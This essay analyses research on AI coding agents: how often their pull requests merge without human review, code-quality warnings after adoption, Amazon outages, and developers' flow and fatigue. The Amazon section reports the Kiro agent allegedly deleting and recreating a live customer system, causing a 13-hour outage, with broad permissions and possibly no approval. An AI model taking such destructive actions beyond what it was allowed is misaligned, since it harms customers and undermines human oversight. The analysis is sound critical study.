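At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32% in about a year. Public repositories can show whether this happens elsewhere, because anyone can see who commented on a change before it was merged. Three 2026 analyses of GitHub, the largest host of public code, appear to contradict each other. In one, 79% of merged changes that people made with AI had no feedback from anyone else. In another, the unreviewed share of agents' changes fell to about 12%, slightly below the human share.

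### Who counts as a reviewer

Much of this disagreement comes from definitions. Suppose a developer has an agent fix the invoice export and opens a pull request with the result. She reads the change, comments on customers with no invoices, has the agent correct the code, and merges the pull request without any colleague looking at it.

Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, would call this change unreviewed, because they ignore feedback from AI bots and from whoever opened the pull request. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, would call it reviewed, because a human took part in the discussion, even though she was the pull request's author. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, would call it unreviewed, because they count only a formal review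 by another person within eight weeks.

| Study | Sample | Period | AI changes merged unreviewed | Other changes merged unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | About 200,000 closed pull requests in popular repositories | From each repository's first AI pull request to its last | 79% (if a person opened them) | 20% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 2,860 repositories with at least ten stars (users' bookmarks) | May 2025 to February 2026 | Over 50% at first, about 12% at the end | About 14% |
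| Bodkin and colleagues | 2,135 repositories from prominent AI projects | Early 2024, and October 2025 to June 2026 | 29% in June 2026 | 21% in June 2026 |

The definitions also explain an odd result in *On Autopilot?*. When a person opened the pull request, 79% of merged AI changes had no outside feedback, but when an agent opened it under its own account, fewer than 2% lacked it. In the second case, the agent counts as the creator, so comments from the developer who gave it the task count as outside feedback. The same developer could read the same code equally carefully and end up in either group, depending on whose account opened the pull request.

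Agarwal and colleagues also report figures closer to Gao's definition. Averaged across projects, 34.5% of agents' merged changes had no human review and another 40.1% had comments only from their author, so about 75% had no second person involved, compared with 52% of human changes. These averages count a one-person hobby project as much as a large one, which is probably why the human figure is so much higher than Gao's 20%. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the developer who started the agent is an independent reviewer if the agent is considered the author, but is checking her own work if it is considered a tool. The first view has some merit for catching mistakes, since she didn't write the code. But when only she has read it, nobody else on the project has learned how it works.

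Gao and colleagues also divided contributors by how much of the project's existing code they had written. Among AI changes opened by people who had written none of it, 87% were merged without outside feedback, and merging took a little over four hours on average. For the half of contributors who owned the most code, the share was 61%. It seems strange that projects would check newcomers' AI changes least, when newcomers' hand-written changes got the most reviews on average.

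However, a stranger usually can't merge code into someone else's project, so either a maintainer merged these changes without writing a comment, or many of the "newcomers" weren't strangers. The researchers measured ownership just before each project's first AI pull request, so someone who joined the team a week later would still count as having written no code, as would an old member with a new account. The researchers suspect the AI changes were mostly easy tasks, but they didn't test this. The AI changes came from only 1,797 contributors, compared with 24,000 for the human ones, so a fairly small number of very active people could account for much of the 79%.

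### Is unreviewed merging becoming rarer?

Agarwal and colleagues followed the same repositories over time. In mid-2025, projects merged over half of agents' changes without human review, but by February 2026 that share had fallen close to the share for humans' changes. The researchers interpret the drop as developers giving up an early willingness to merge agents' work unchecked.

Part of the fall in the unreviewed share may reflect a change in which projects used agents. In the median project, the share was near zero in every month for both agents and humans, so the high early figure came from a minority of projects. The overall share would fall if those projects began reviewing, but also if projects that already reviewed changes started to use agents more.

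The share of repositories that merged *all* their agents' changes unreviewed fell from 34% to 13%, but this measure depends on how many changes each repository has. If every change had a 34% chance of going unreviewed, a repository with one agent change in a month would have a 34% chance of reviewing none. With two changes, the chance would be 0.34 × 0.34, or about 12%. The share could therefore fall just because repositories used agents more often.

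What counts as review may also have changed. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Duma and others in which human involvement in AI-written pull requests often consisted of steering the agent. As developers learn to correct agents by commenting on pull requests, more of them will contain a human comment, even if nobody reads the code more closely. Agarwal and colleagues found only modest growth in reviews by a second person, which fits this explanation.

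*Habituation at the Gate* found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they gained experience with agents' code, which seems to conflict with the previous result. Both can be true, because a project may start requiring a review of every agent change while each reviewer spends less effort on the hundredth change than on the first.

Projects also seem to choose which agent changes to check. Among projects that merged some changes unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests had no human review, compared with 41% of refactorings (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. For human changes, the unreviewed share varied only from 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues think these projects are judging risk, which would be a sensible use of limited attention.

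Unreviewed tests may be riskier than they look, though. A faulty test doesn't crash anything, but later reviewers rely on it. If an agent's test for an invoice export omits the case of a customer with no invoices, and nobody reads the test, the next reviewer sees it pass and has less reason to check that case herself.

### Prolific submitters or AI use?

Bodkin and colleagues studied code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run prominent AI projects. Reviewers looked at about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI use. The review rate was typically lower for changes that did show traces, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points.

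That comparison pools all pull requests, so a repository with 1,000 of them counts a hundred times as much as one with ten. The researchers also calculated averages that weight each repository by its number of core committers, the people who regularly add code to it. In June 2026, the pooled review rates were 79% without AI and 71% with it. When weighted by core committers, both rates were 78%.

Two invented projects show how this can happen. Each one reviews AI changes exactly as often as other changes:

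| | Team project | Solo project |
|---|---|---|
| Core committers | 19 | 1 |
| Share of changes reviewed | 80% | 40% |
| Changes without AI | 950 | 50 |
| Changes with AI | 75 | 25 |

Reviewers look at 780 of the 1,000 changes made without AI (78%), with 760 in the team project and 20 in the solo project. They look at 70 of the 100 changes made with AI (70%), with 60 in the team project and 10 in the solo project. The pooled review rate is therefore eight percentage points lower for AI changes, although within each project the rate is the same for both kinds of change. The gap arises because the solo developer, who has few colleagues to review her work, made 25% of the AI changes but only 5% of the others.

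Weighting by core committers makes the team project count 19 times as much as the solo one for both kinds of change. The average is then (19 × 80% + 1 × 40%) / 20, or 78%, with or without AI, so the gap disappears.

But weighting can also hide a real difference. Suppose the solo developer gets 80% of her hand-written changes reviewed and only 40% of her AI changes. The pooled review rates are then 80% for hand-written changes and 70% for AI changes. After weighting, they are 80% and 78%, because her project counts for only a twentieth of the total. The result in the real data therefore means the gap is concentrated in repositories with many AI changes and relatively few core committers. To find out whether AI use matters within those repositories, researchers would have to compare AI changes with other changes in the same repository.

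The comparison is also imprecise because many AI tools leave no trace. Bodkin and colleagues found signs of AI in 17% of pull requests by the spring of 2026 and describe this as a minimum. If the group without traces also includes many AI changes, the true gap could be larger than the measured one.

The number of pull requests an account merges makes a much bigger difference to human review than the AI label. The eight-point gap excludes 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters studied, which the researchers call fleet operators. By June 2026, people reviewed only 20% of the changes from these accounts. The rate was typically around 40% in repositories that were active throughout the study, so part of the decline comes from repositories that became active later.

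The study's monthly counts, added together, show that the share of merged changes that had a human review fell from 76% in early 2024 to 69% in the second quarter of 2026. Without the fleet operators, it was about 77% in both periods. The 40 fleet operators active in that last quarter contributed 15% of the merged changes and 38% of the unreviewed ones. Each merged about 550 pull requests on average, or six a day. Few colleagues would have time to read that many from one person.

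This suggests that how much someone submits, and to which project, affects review more than whether a change shows signs of AI. But it doesn't rule out AI as a cause of reduced review. Bodkin and colleagues defined fleet operators by volume alone and didn't check whether they used agents. Fleet operators were already getting less review in early 2024, when people reviewed about half of their changes, but the number of active fleet accounts grew from 13 to 40 between then and spring 2026. If agents made some of these operators so prolific, AI reduced review by raising their output, and a comparison that excludes them misses that effect.

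Even where review remained just as common, it seems to have become less thorough. Among changes without traces of AI, reviewers wrote about four comments per 1,000 changed lines in early 2024 and 1.8 in June 2026. The average reviewed change also grew from about 370 lines to 600, so comments per change fell only from about 1.45 to 1.10. AI changes drew about the same number of comments per change. Some of the added lines may not need much comment, since the researchers didn't exclude software-generated files.

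Few projects have rules that would prevent unreviewed merges of AI code. Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found AI policies in 118 of GitHub's 1,000 most-starred repositories. About three quarters of those policies required human involvement, so fewer than one in ten of the repositories had such a requirement.

### When software is the only reviewer

Some changes that no person reviews still get comments from a reviewing agent. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined agents' pull requests that had review comments but no formal approval or rejection. Developers merged 45% of the 281 that only software had commented on, and 68% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on.

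Chowdhury and colleagues blame noisy feedback when developers abandon pull requests that only software has commented on. In 60% of these abandoned pull requests, at most 30% of the comments concerned something important, such as a crash or a security weakness. But the researchers didn't calculate this share for merged pull requests. If the comments on those were equally noisy, noise can't explain why the others were abandoned.

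The comparison may also reverse cause and effect. A maintainer who doesn't want a feature has no reason to comment on it, so unwanted changes will tend to have comments only from bots. The most common bot among the abandoned pull requests was a security scanner, which presumably comments mainly when it finds a possible weakness. A low merge rate may also mean that developers rejected poor code, so it isn't bad in itself.

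### After the merge

None of these studies counted defects that appeared after merging, so they can't show how much harm skipping human review did. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study by McIntosh and others, which linked participation in review to fewer defects after release in three software projects. That is a reason to expect harm, but the finding may not apply here because people wrote the code in those projects and automated review was far less capable.

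Comparing faults in reviewed and unreviewed changes wouldn't show whether review helps, because projects choose what to review. For example, a team might have 100 bug fixes, 10 of them faulty, and 100 changes to tests, two of them faulty. If the team reviews only the bug fixes and catches half of their faults, five faulty bug fixes remain, compared with two faulty test changes. The reviewed changes would still have more faults, even though review removed five. A fair comparison would need changes of similar risk and would have to separate careful reviews from silent approvals.

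*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) studies open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. It uses a difference-in-differences design, as He and colleagues did inside one company. According to its subtitle, adoption increases speed in the short term and complexity in the long term. If complex code takes longer to change, the added complexity slows later work and offsets some of the early gain.

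The researchers also examined static-analysis warnings. A static analyser is a program that reads code without running it and flags likely problems, such as a variable that nothing uses. They collected 195,010 warnings from an analyser called SonarQube for the projects that adopted Cursor. The average number of new warnings rose after adoption in 16 of 20 categories and fell in four. The largest increases were in these four categories, measured in new warnings per repository per month:

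| Type of warning | Increase after adoption |
|---|---|
| Naming conventions | 21.3 |
| Code hygiene, such as unused variables and leftover notes | 16.2 |
| Code complexity, such as deeply nested functions | 15.3 |
| Code style | 14.8 |

Complexity warnings tripled, from 7.6 to 22.9 a month. But this breakdown compares adopters only with themselves before adoption, and it counts warnings per repository, not per line. If a team writes 1,000 lines a month with eight warnings and then 3,000 lines with 24, its warnings triple but the rate per line stays the same. The team still has three times as many warnings to deal with, and the researchers conclude that quality checks need to grow with the speed of development.

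The categories also differ in how much they matter. A poorly chosen name rarely harms a customer, and software can correct many style problems automatically. Complexity is a more serious problem for review. In the experiment by Singh and others, developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, so accepting complex code now may make later reviews less reliable. Such problems seldom lead anyone to revert a change, which fits the stable revert rate at He and colleagues' company.

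The study doesn't show that a lack of review caused the warnings. Cursor may produce wordier code that reviewers read and accept, or projects may have reviewed less as they sped up. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by checking whether warnings rose as much in projects that kept reviewing every change.

### An outage at Amazon

In December 2025, an outage hit Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, what they are spending. According to The Decoder, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, caused the 13-hour outage by deleting and recreating a system that customers used. The newspaper's account relied on four Amazon employees, according to The Stack.

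Amazon disputes the cause, saying the interruption was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected one service in one of the company's 39 geographic regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts, but that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. The Decoder reports that Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

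These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Broad permissions made the deletion possible but don't explain why anyone or anything attempted it. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage by hand. But an engineer who types a deletion command has chosen to delete something, whereas one who supervises an agent may approve the command without reading it. It is unclear from Amazon's statements whether Kiro asked for approval. If it did, the failure resembles the approval of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. If someone had turned off the approval prompts, nobody had a chance to refuse the command.

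A lack of review probably played a part, but of access rather than code. Amazon's later safeguards included mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. This suggests that an engineer could previously get such access without a colleague's agreement. A reviewer of pull requests might never have seen the deletion, since an agent with direct access to a live system can change it without merging any code. Narrower permissions would have prevented the damage even if nobody was paying attention, whereas a second person would have helped only if they had read the access request and understood what it allowed.

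The case therefore provides little evidence about the risk of merging unreviewed code, and it can't show whether agents cause more outages than people do. Amazon told reporters that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it was assessing a product it sells.

In March 2026, a dispute arose over the role of AI-assisted changes in outages on Amazon's shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four serious incidents in one week, including one that locked shoppers out of the checkout for six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal briefing note that listed, among the contributing factors, new uses of generative AI that lacked fully established safeguards. Roytburg, citing the *Financial Times*, adds that someone removed a reference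 to AI-assisted changes from the note before the meeting.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the one involving AI tools, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said its own systems let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. The company told Fortune (2026) that it doesn't require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, contrary to the Ars Technica headline.

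If Amazon's account is accurate, the engineer made an error of commission by following the agent's bad advice. Reviewing the agent's code would not have helped, because the agent wrote none. Someone needed to check where the advice came from. A colleague who relied on the same wiki might have given the engineer the same answer.

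## Flow, exhaustion and working hours

Many developers now spend a good part of the day supervising an AI coding agent. Some say that, as a result, they have lost the deep concentration they used to enjoy, while others say agents have made programming fun again. Both may be right, because work can become more enjoyable even if it is less absorbing.

### Can supervising agents produce flow?

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who introduced the idea of flow, said it requires a clear goal, quick and unambiguous feedback, and a task that stretches a person's skill. People get anxious if the task is too hard and bored if it is too easy. In *Theory of Developer Momentum*, Starr, Mann and Storey (2026) add a fourth condition from his account, the freedom to concentrate. Researchers don't seem to have compared hand-coding and agent work on these conditions, but the way each kind of work proceeds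 suggests how they would differ.

A developer who fixes the invoice export by hand has a clear goal, which is to make the missing row appear, and she can run the test at any time to check. But coding by hand doesn't guarantee flow, because the difficulty isn't always right for it. Writing the tenth similar test is dull, and a fault that nobody can reproduce may be too hard. Starr and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which most of the 17 developers reported less than full flow while coding.

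If she watches one agent do the repair, the goal stays the same, but most of the feedback is about the agent's actions instead of her own. She may wait a minute or more to learn whether her instruction was good. The difficulty also rises sharply when she goes from watching, which takes little skill, to judging the finished change, which may take a lot.

Short exchanges suit flow better. *Good Vibrations?* (2025) is a qualitative study of vibe coding, building software by describing it to an AI in conversation, often without reading the code closely. Participants described flow and joy, and the researchers think rapid versions of an idea give people constant feedback on their progress. But reading code takes longer than trying a change, which gives an answer in seconds, so careful review may be the part of agent work that fits flow least.

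Running several background agents slows the feedback further. If a developer starts three agents five minutes apart and each takes 15 minutes, one finishes every five minutes, but she still waits 15 minutes for the result of any one instruction. Meanwhile, she has been thinking about the other two tasks. She has three clear goals but can't concentrate freely on any of them because another agent may need her attention.

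A developer might still become absorbed in managing several agents, as people do in strategy games. Flow doesn't depend on typing code, since developers in a diary study that Starr and colleagues cite also experienced it while answering email and reading documentation. But while she is absorbed in keeping her agents busy, she isn't necessarily concentrating on their code, so this kind of flow might do little to improve her review.

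### What developers report

In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) asked 48 people who program with AI, 33 of them software engineers, to rate their agreement with 26 statements on a five-point scale, once for programming with AI and once for programming without it. Agreement with "I enter a deep focus state where time passes unnoticed" averaged 4.25 without AI and 3.02 with it. Twenty-six people rated this statement lower with AI, 18 rated it the same and four rated it higher.

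With AI, respondents also felt less control over the design of their code (3.38 compared with 4.54 without it) and more often lost track of what a piece of code was supposed to do (3.73 compared with 2.85). They reported switching between tasks more, though this difference didn't pass the researchers' stricter statistical check. Ratings for writing, restructuring and fixing code hardly differed.

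Mali and colleagues suggest that people lose focus because they switch tasks or sit idle while AI works. That is plausible, but they didn't test whether the people who switched more were the ones who lost focus. They also didn't define "programming with AI", so one respondent may have been thinking of line completion and another of a set of background agents. Respondents rated programming with and without AI side by side, which encourages them to contrast the two, and they had to rate programming without AI partly from memory.

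Expectations may also have influenced the answers. Nine other respondents had never programmed with AI, and they rated it much lower overall than its users did.

An earlier survey, reported in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026), had more favourable results. It questioned professional engineers in October 2024 and April 2025, and 95 took part both times. They rated how AI affected their flow, with 3 meaning no change and 5 much better. Among those who answered both times, the average went from 3.54 to 3.36, so they still thought AI helped slightly, and the decline could be due to chance. Over the same six months, the share who said AI had worsened their flow, mental effort or feedback rose from 14% to 27%. One engineer reported less time "in the zone" because of more frequent context switching.

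These surveys conflict less than they seem to. Vella and Blincoe defined flow as working seamlessly and concentrating without interruptions. A chatbot can help with that by saving a web search, even if developers never become absorbed enough to lose track of time. Their respondents mostly used GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, before more independent agents became widespread. The move from suggestions to agents could explain why the later survey's results look worse, but neither survey compared the two kinds of tool.

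Developers' enjoyment of their work has held up better than their absorption in it. Experienced developers surveyed for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) rated their enjoyment of coding with agents, compared with coding without them, at 5.11 out of 6. They preferred to stay in control rather than delegate completely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 72% of respondents said agents made coding more enjoyable, and the same share said agents reduced the mental effort of their tasks.

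Yet 63% of the people in that survey rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents did so while also agreeing that agents reduced their workload. Both can be true. If an agent takes over the four easy hours of a six-hour task and leaves the two hardest, the developer has less to do, but each remaining hour is more tiring than the average hour was before.

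Starr and colleagues distinguish flow from momentum, the experience of making progress towards a goal. A developer supervising three agents could feel strong momentum from finishing one task after another without being absorbed in any of them. Supervising agents probably makes deep absorption rarer, especially with several at once, even though many developers find the work easier and more pleasant overall.

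### More work, in more of the day

Employees talked about momentum in a field study of a US technology company with about 200 people, which Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, conducted from April to December 2025. They described the research, still in progress, in *Harvard Business Review*. They observed people at work two days a week, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*. Ye told Laura Counts, who interviewed her for the university, that she also conducted more than 40 interviews across the company.

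Ye and Ranganathan found that AI expanded people's work in three ways. Employees took on tasks that someone else would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so work filled time that used to be a break. They also did more at once, for example reviewing code while AI worked in the background, and some ran several agents.

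Running several agents is much more common at some companies. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI ran at least five agents at once at some point during the study period. Only 10.7% never ran more than one at a time.

People at the company in the Berkeley study described momentum and new abilities when discussing individual moments with AI. But some felt busier, more stretched and less able to disconnect when they looked back over their work as a whole. Developers may therefore answer differently when asked about a session than when asked about a month, and most of the surveys on enjoyment don't separate the two.

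The company offered everyone an AI subscription but didn't require anyone to use it, according to ITPro. Ye thinks voluntary effort can still turn into an obligation when people produce more out of excitement and their managers come to expect that output.

Observation over eight months is good evidence of how work spread at this company, but weaker evidence that AI caused the change, because the researchers had no similar company without AI for comparison. Press accounts have gone further than Ye does. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, writes that the heavier workload led to more burnout and made the workplace less efficient in the long run. Ye's comment to Counts was more a warning than a measured result. Ye said that constant switching and too little recovery can impair judgement and increase errors.

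Figures on working hours also support this but are hard to interpret. Scientific American describes a report on more than 500 developers by Multitudes, which sells analysis of software teams' work. The developers merged 27.2% more pull requests, and their commits outside usual hours rose by 19.6%. If their total commits grew as fast as their pull requests, the share made out of hours would have fallen slightly, for example from 10% to 9.4%. They would then have been working more in the evening without moving work there from the day.

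At the company that He and colleagues studied, off-hours activity rose from 7% to 11%, which suggests that some work shifted outside normal hours. But an agent left running can commit code while its user is asleep, so neither figure directly measures hours of human work.

### Mental fatigue and the number of tools

In January 2026, researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers in many occupations at large companies. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI reported what the researchers call "brain fry". Among people in software engineering, the share was 17% according to Search Engine Journal's *Marketers Report Highest Rates Of AI ‘Brain Fry,’ Report Finds* and 18% according to ITPro.

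Respondents reported whether they had ever had mental fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools" that exceeded their cognitive capacity. This wording combines the symptom with its cause, so a developer who was exhausted after six meetings and an afternoon with agents couldn't report the exhaustion without also blaming AI. Because the question covered any past occurrence, the 14% could include people who felt this way only once.

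The comparison between workers whose AI tools needed more and less oversight is more relevant to developers who use agents. Workers whose tools needed close monitoring reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose tools needed less. Jobs that require close checking may be more tiring even without AI, so monitoring the AI may not explain the whole difference.

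Coverage of the survey often mentions a limit of three tools. People rated whether AI made them more productive on a scale from 1 to 5, and Isarta's *Brain Fry* gives the averages:

| AI tools used | Self-rated productivity |
|---|---|
| One | 3.3 |
| Two | 3.8 |
| Three | 4.1 |
| Four or more | 3.7 |

Rogelberg writes that productivity "plummeted" with four or more tools, but people with that many still rated their productivity higher than people with one did. The averages also come from different people, who may have different jobs, so they don't show that a given worker would do better by dropping her fourth tool. Nor does the number of tools measure the number of agents, since a developer with six Claude Code sessions uses only one tool. The survey therefore can't support a limit of three agents, even though many practitioners have settled on about that number.

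The researchers also found a benefit. People who used AI to replace routine tasks had burnout scores 15% lower than others, but their mental fatigue was no lower. Burnout, as the survey measured it, is mainly emotional exhaustion, which builds up over time. Brain fry is a short-term strain on attention, and one of the researchers, Gabriella Rosen Kellerman, says it goes away when people take a break. A developer who no longer writes dull tests may therefore like her job more and still be too tired by four o'clock to read a change properly. (Most reviewers at the multinational company in *Level Up!* also found review more draining than before AI.)

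Workers with brain fry also rated the frequency of their major errors 39% higher. The Decoder reports this as 39% more major errors, but a 39% higher score on a rating scale, such as 2.5 instead of 1.8, doesn't show how many errors anyone made. People who feel overwhelmed may also remember their mistakes better.

### Is AI coding addictive?

Some articles describe heavy use of agents as a compulsion. LeadDev's *AI coding is addictive. Engineers are paying the price* (2026) compares it to casino gambling, because the rewards are unpredictable and a session has no natural end. The comparison has some basis, since an agent sometimes solves a hard problem at the first attempt and sometimes fails at an easy one, and another prompt takes only seconds to write. These similarities suggest why using agents could be addictive, but they don't establish that it is.

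The surveys add little. For *The AI Coding Addiction Report* (Spektor, 2026), Coddy, a website for learning to code, surveyed 305 developers who used AI coding tools at least weekly. The report's main result is that developers find Claude Code the hardest tool to put down. If the survey asked which tool is hardest to put down, the question presupposes that people have trouble putting one down. A widely used tool will also get more votes because more people can name it. A company that puts "addiction" in a report's title has an interest in a striking answer, and the sample is small.

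Researchers could mistake absorption for addiction even in a careful survey. Programmers worked late long before agents existed, and they often described it as flow. Mali and colleagues cite an older study in which about 73% of 684 open-source developers said they always or frequently lost track of time while programming. LeadDev's statistic that nearly half of engineers feel emotionally drained every week doesn't establish addiction either, since deadlines or a bad manager can also drain a developer.

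Better evidence would come from people who had decided to stop at a certain hour and repeatedly couldn't, or who kept going although it was harming their sleep or their work. Researchers could ask developers each afternoon when they intended to finish, on days with and without agents, and compare the answers with their activity logs. Francesco Bonacci, a software founder whom Rogelberg quotes, describes feeling compelled to use AI's abilities and ending up with half-finished projects. His account is believable, but one person's experience doesn't show how common the problem is.

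### Compulsion, overload and pressure

A developer who checks on three agents at ten in the evening may have meant to stop at six but stayed curious about what they were building. She may have started more work than she could review during the day. Or she may be behind on pull requests, which her employer counts. Activity logs would look the same in all three cases, but the help she needs depends on the reason.

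A developer who can't leave her agents alone needs a stopping point. LeadDev recommends fixed-length sessions, and she could also decide before starting an agent when she will look at the result. If she has too much to review, a time limit only postpones the work until the next morning, so she should run fewer agents. The BCG researchers recommend a cap on how many agents a person uses at once, according to The Decoder. Ye suggests handling non-urgent AI output in batches so that people keep some uninterrupted time.

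Neither remedy helps much against pressure from an employer. If a company has doubled a developer's target, limiting herself to two agents may just mean she works more evenings to try to reach it. Axios reports that more employers are requiring AI use and that some measure it in performance reviews. In the BCG survey, workers who felt their organisation expected more from them because of AI had mental fatigue scores 12% higher, and those who felt it valued work-life balance had scores 28% lower. The researchers advise companies not to judge productivity by how intensively people use AI.

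Extra work that people choose to do can also become expected. At the company in the Berkeley study, nobody had to use AI, and people took on extra work because they could. If a few enthusiasts work in the evenings and their manager starts to treat their output as normal, colleagues who would rather stop at six come under pressure, even if nobody has set a target. A manager could prevent this by basing expectations on what people finish in ordinary hours, but would first have to ask when they did the work.
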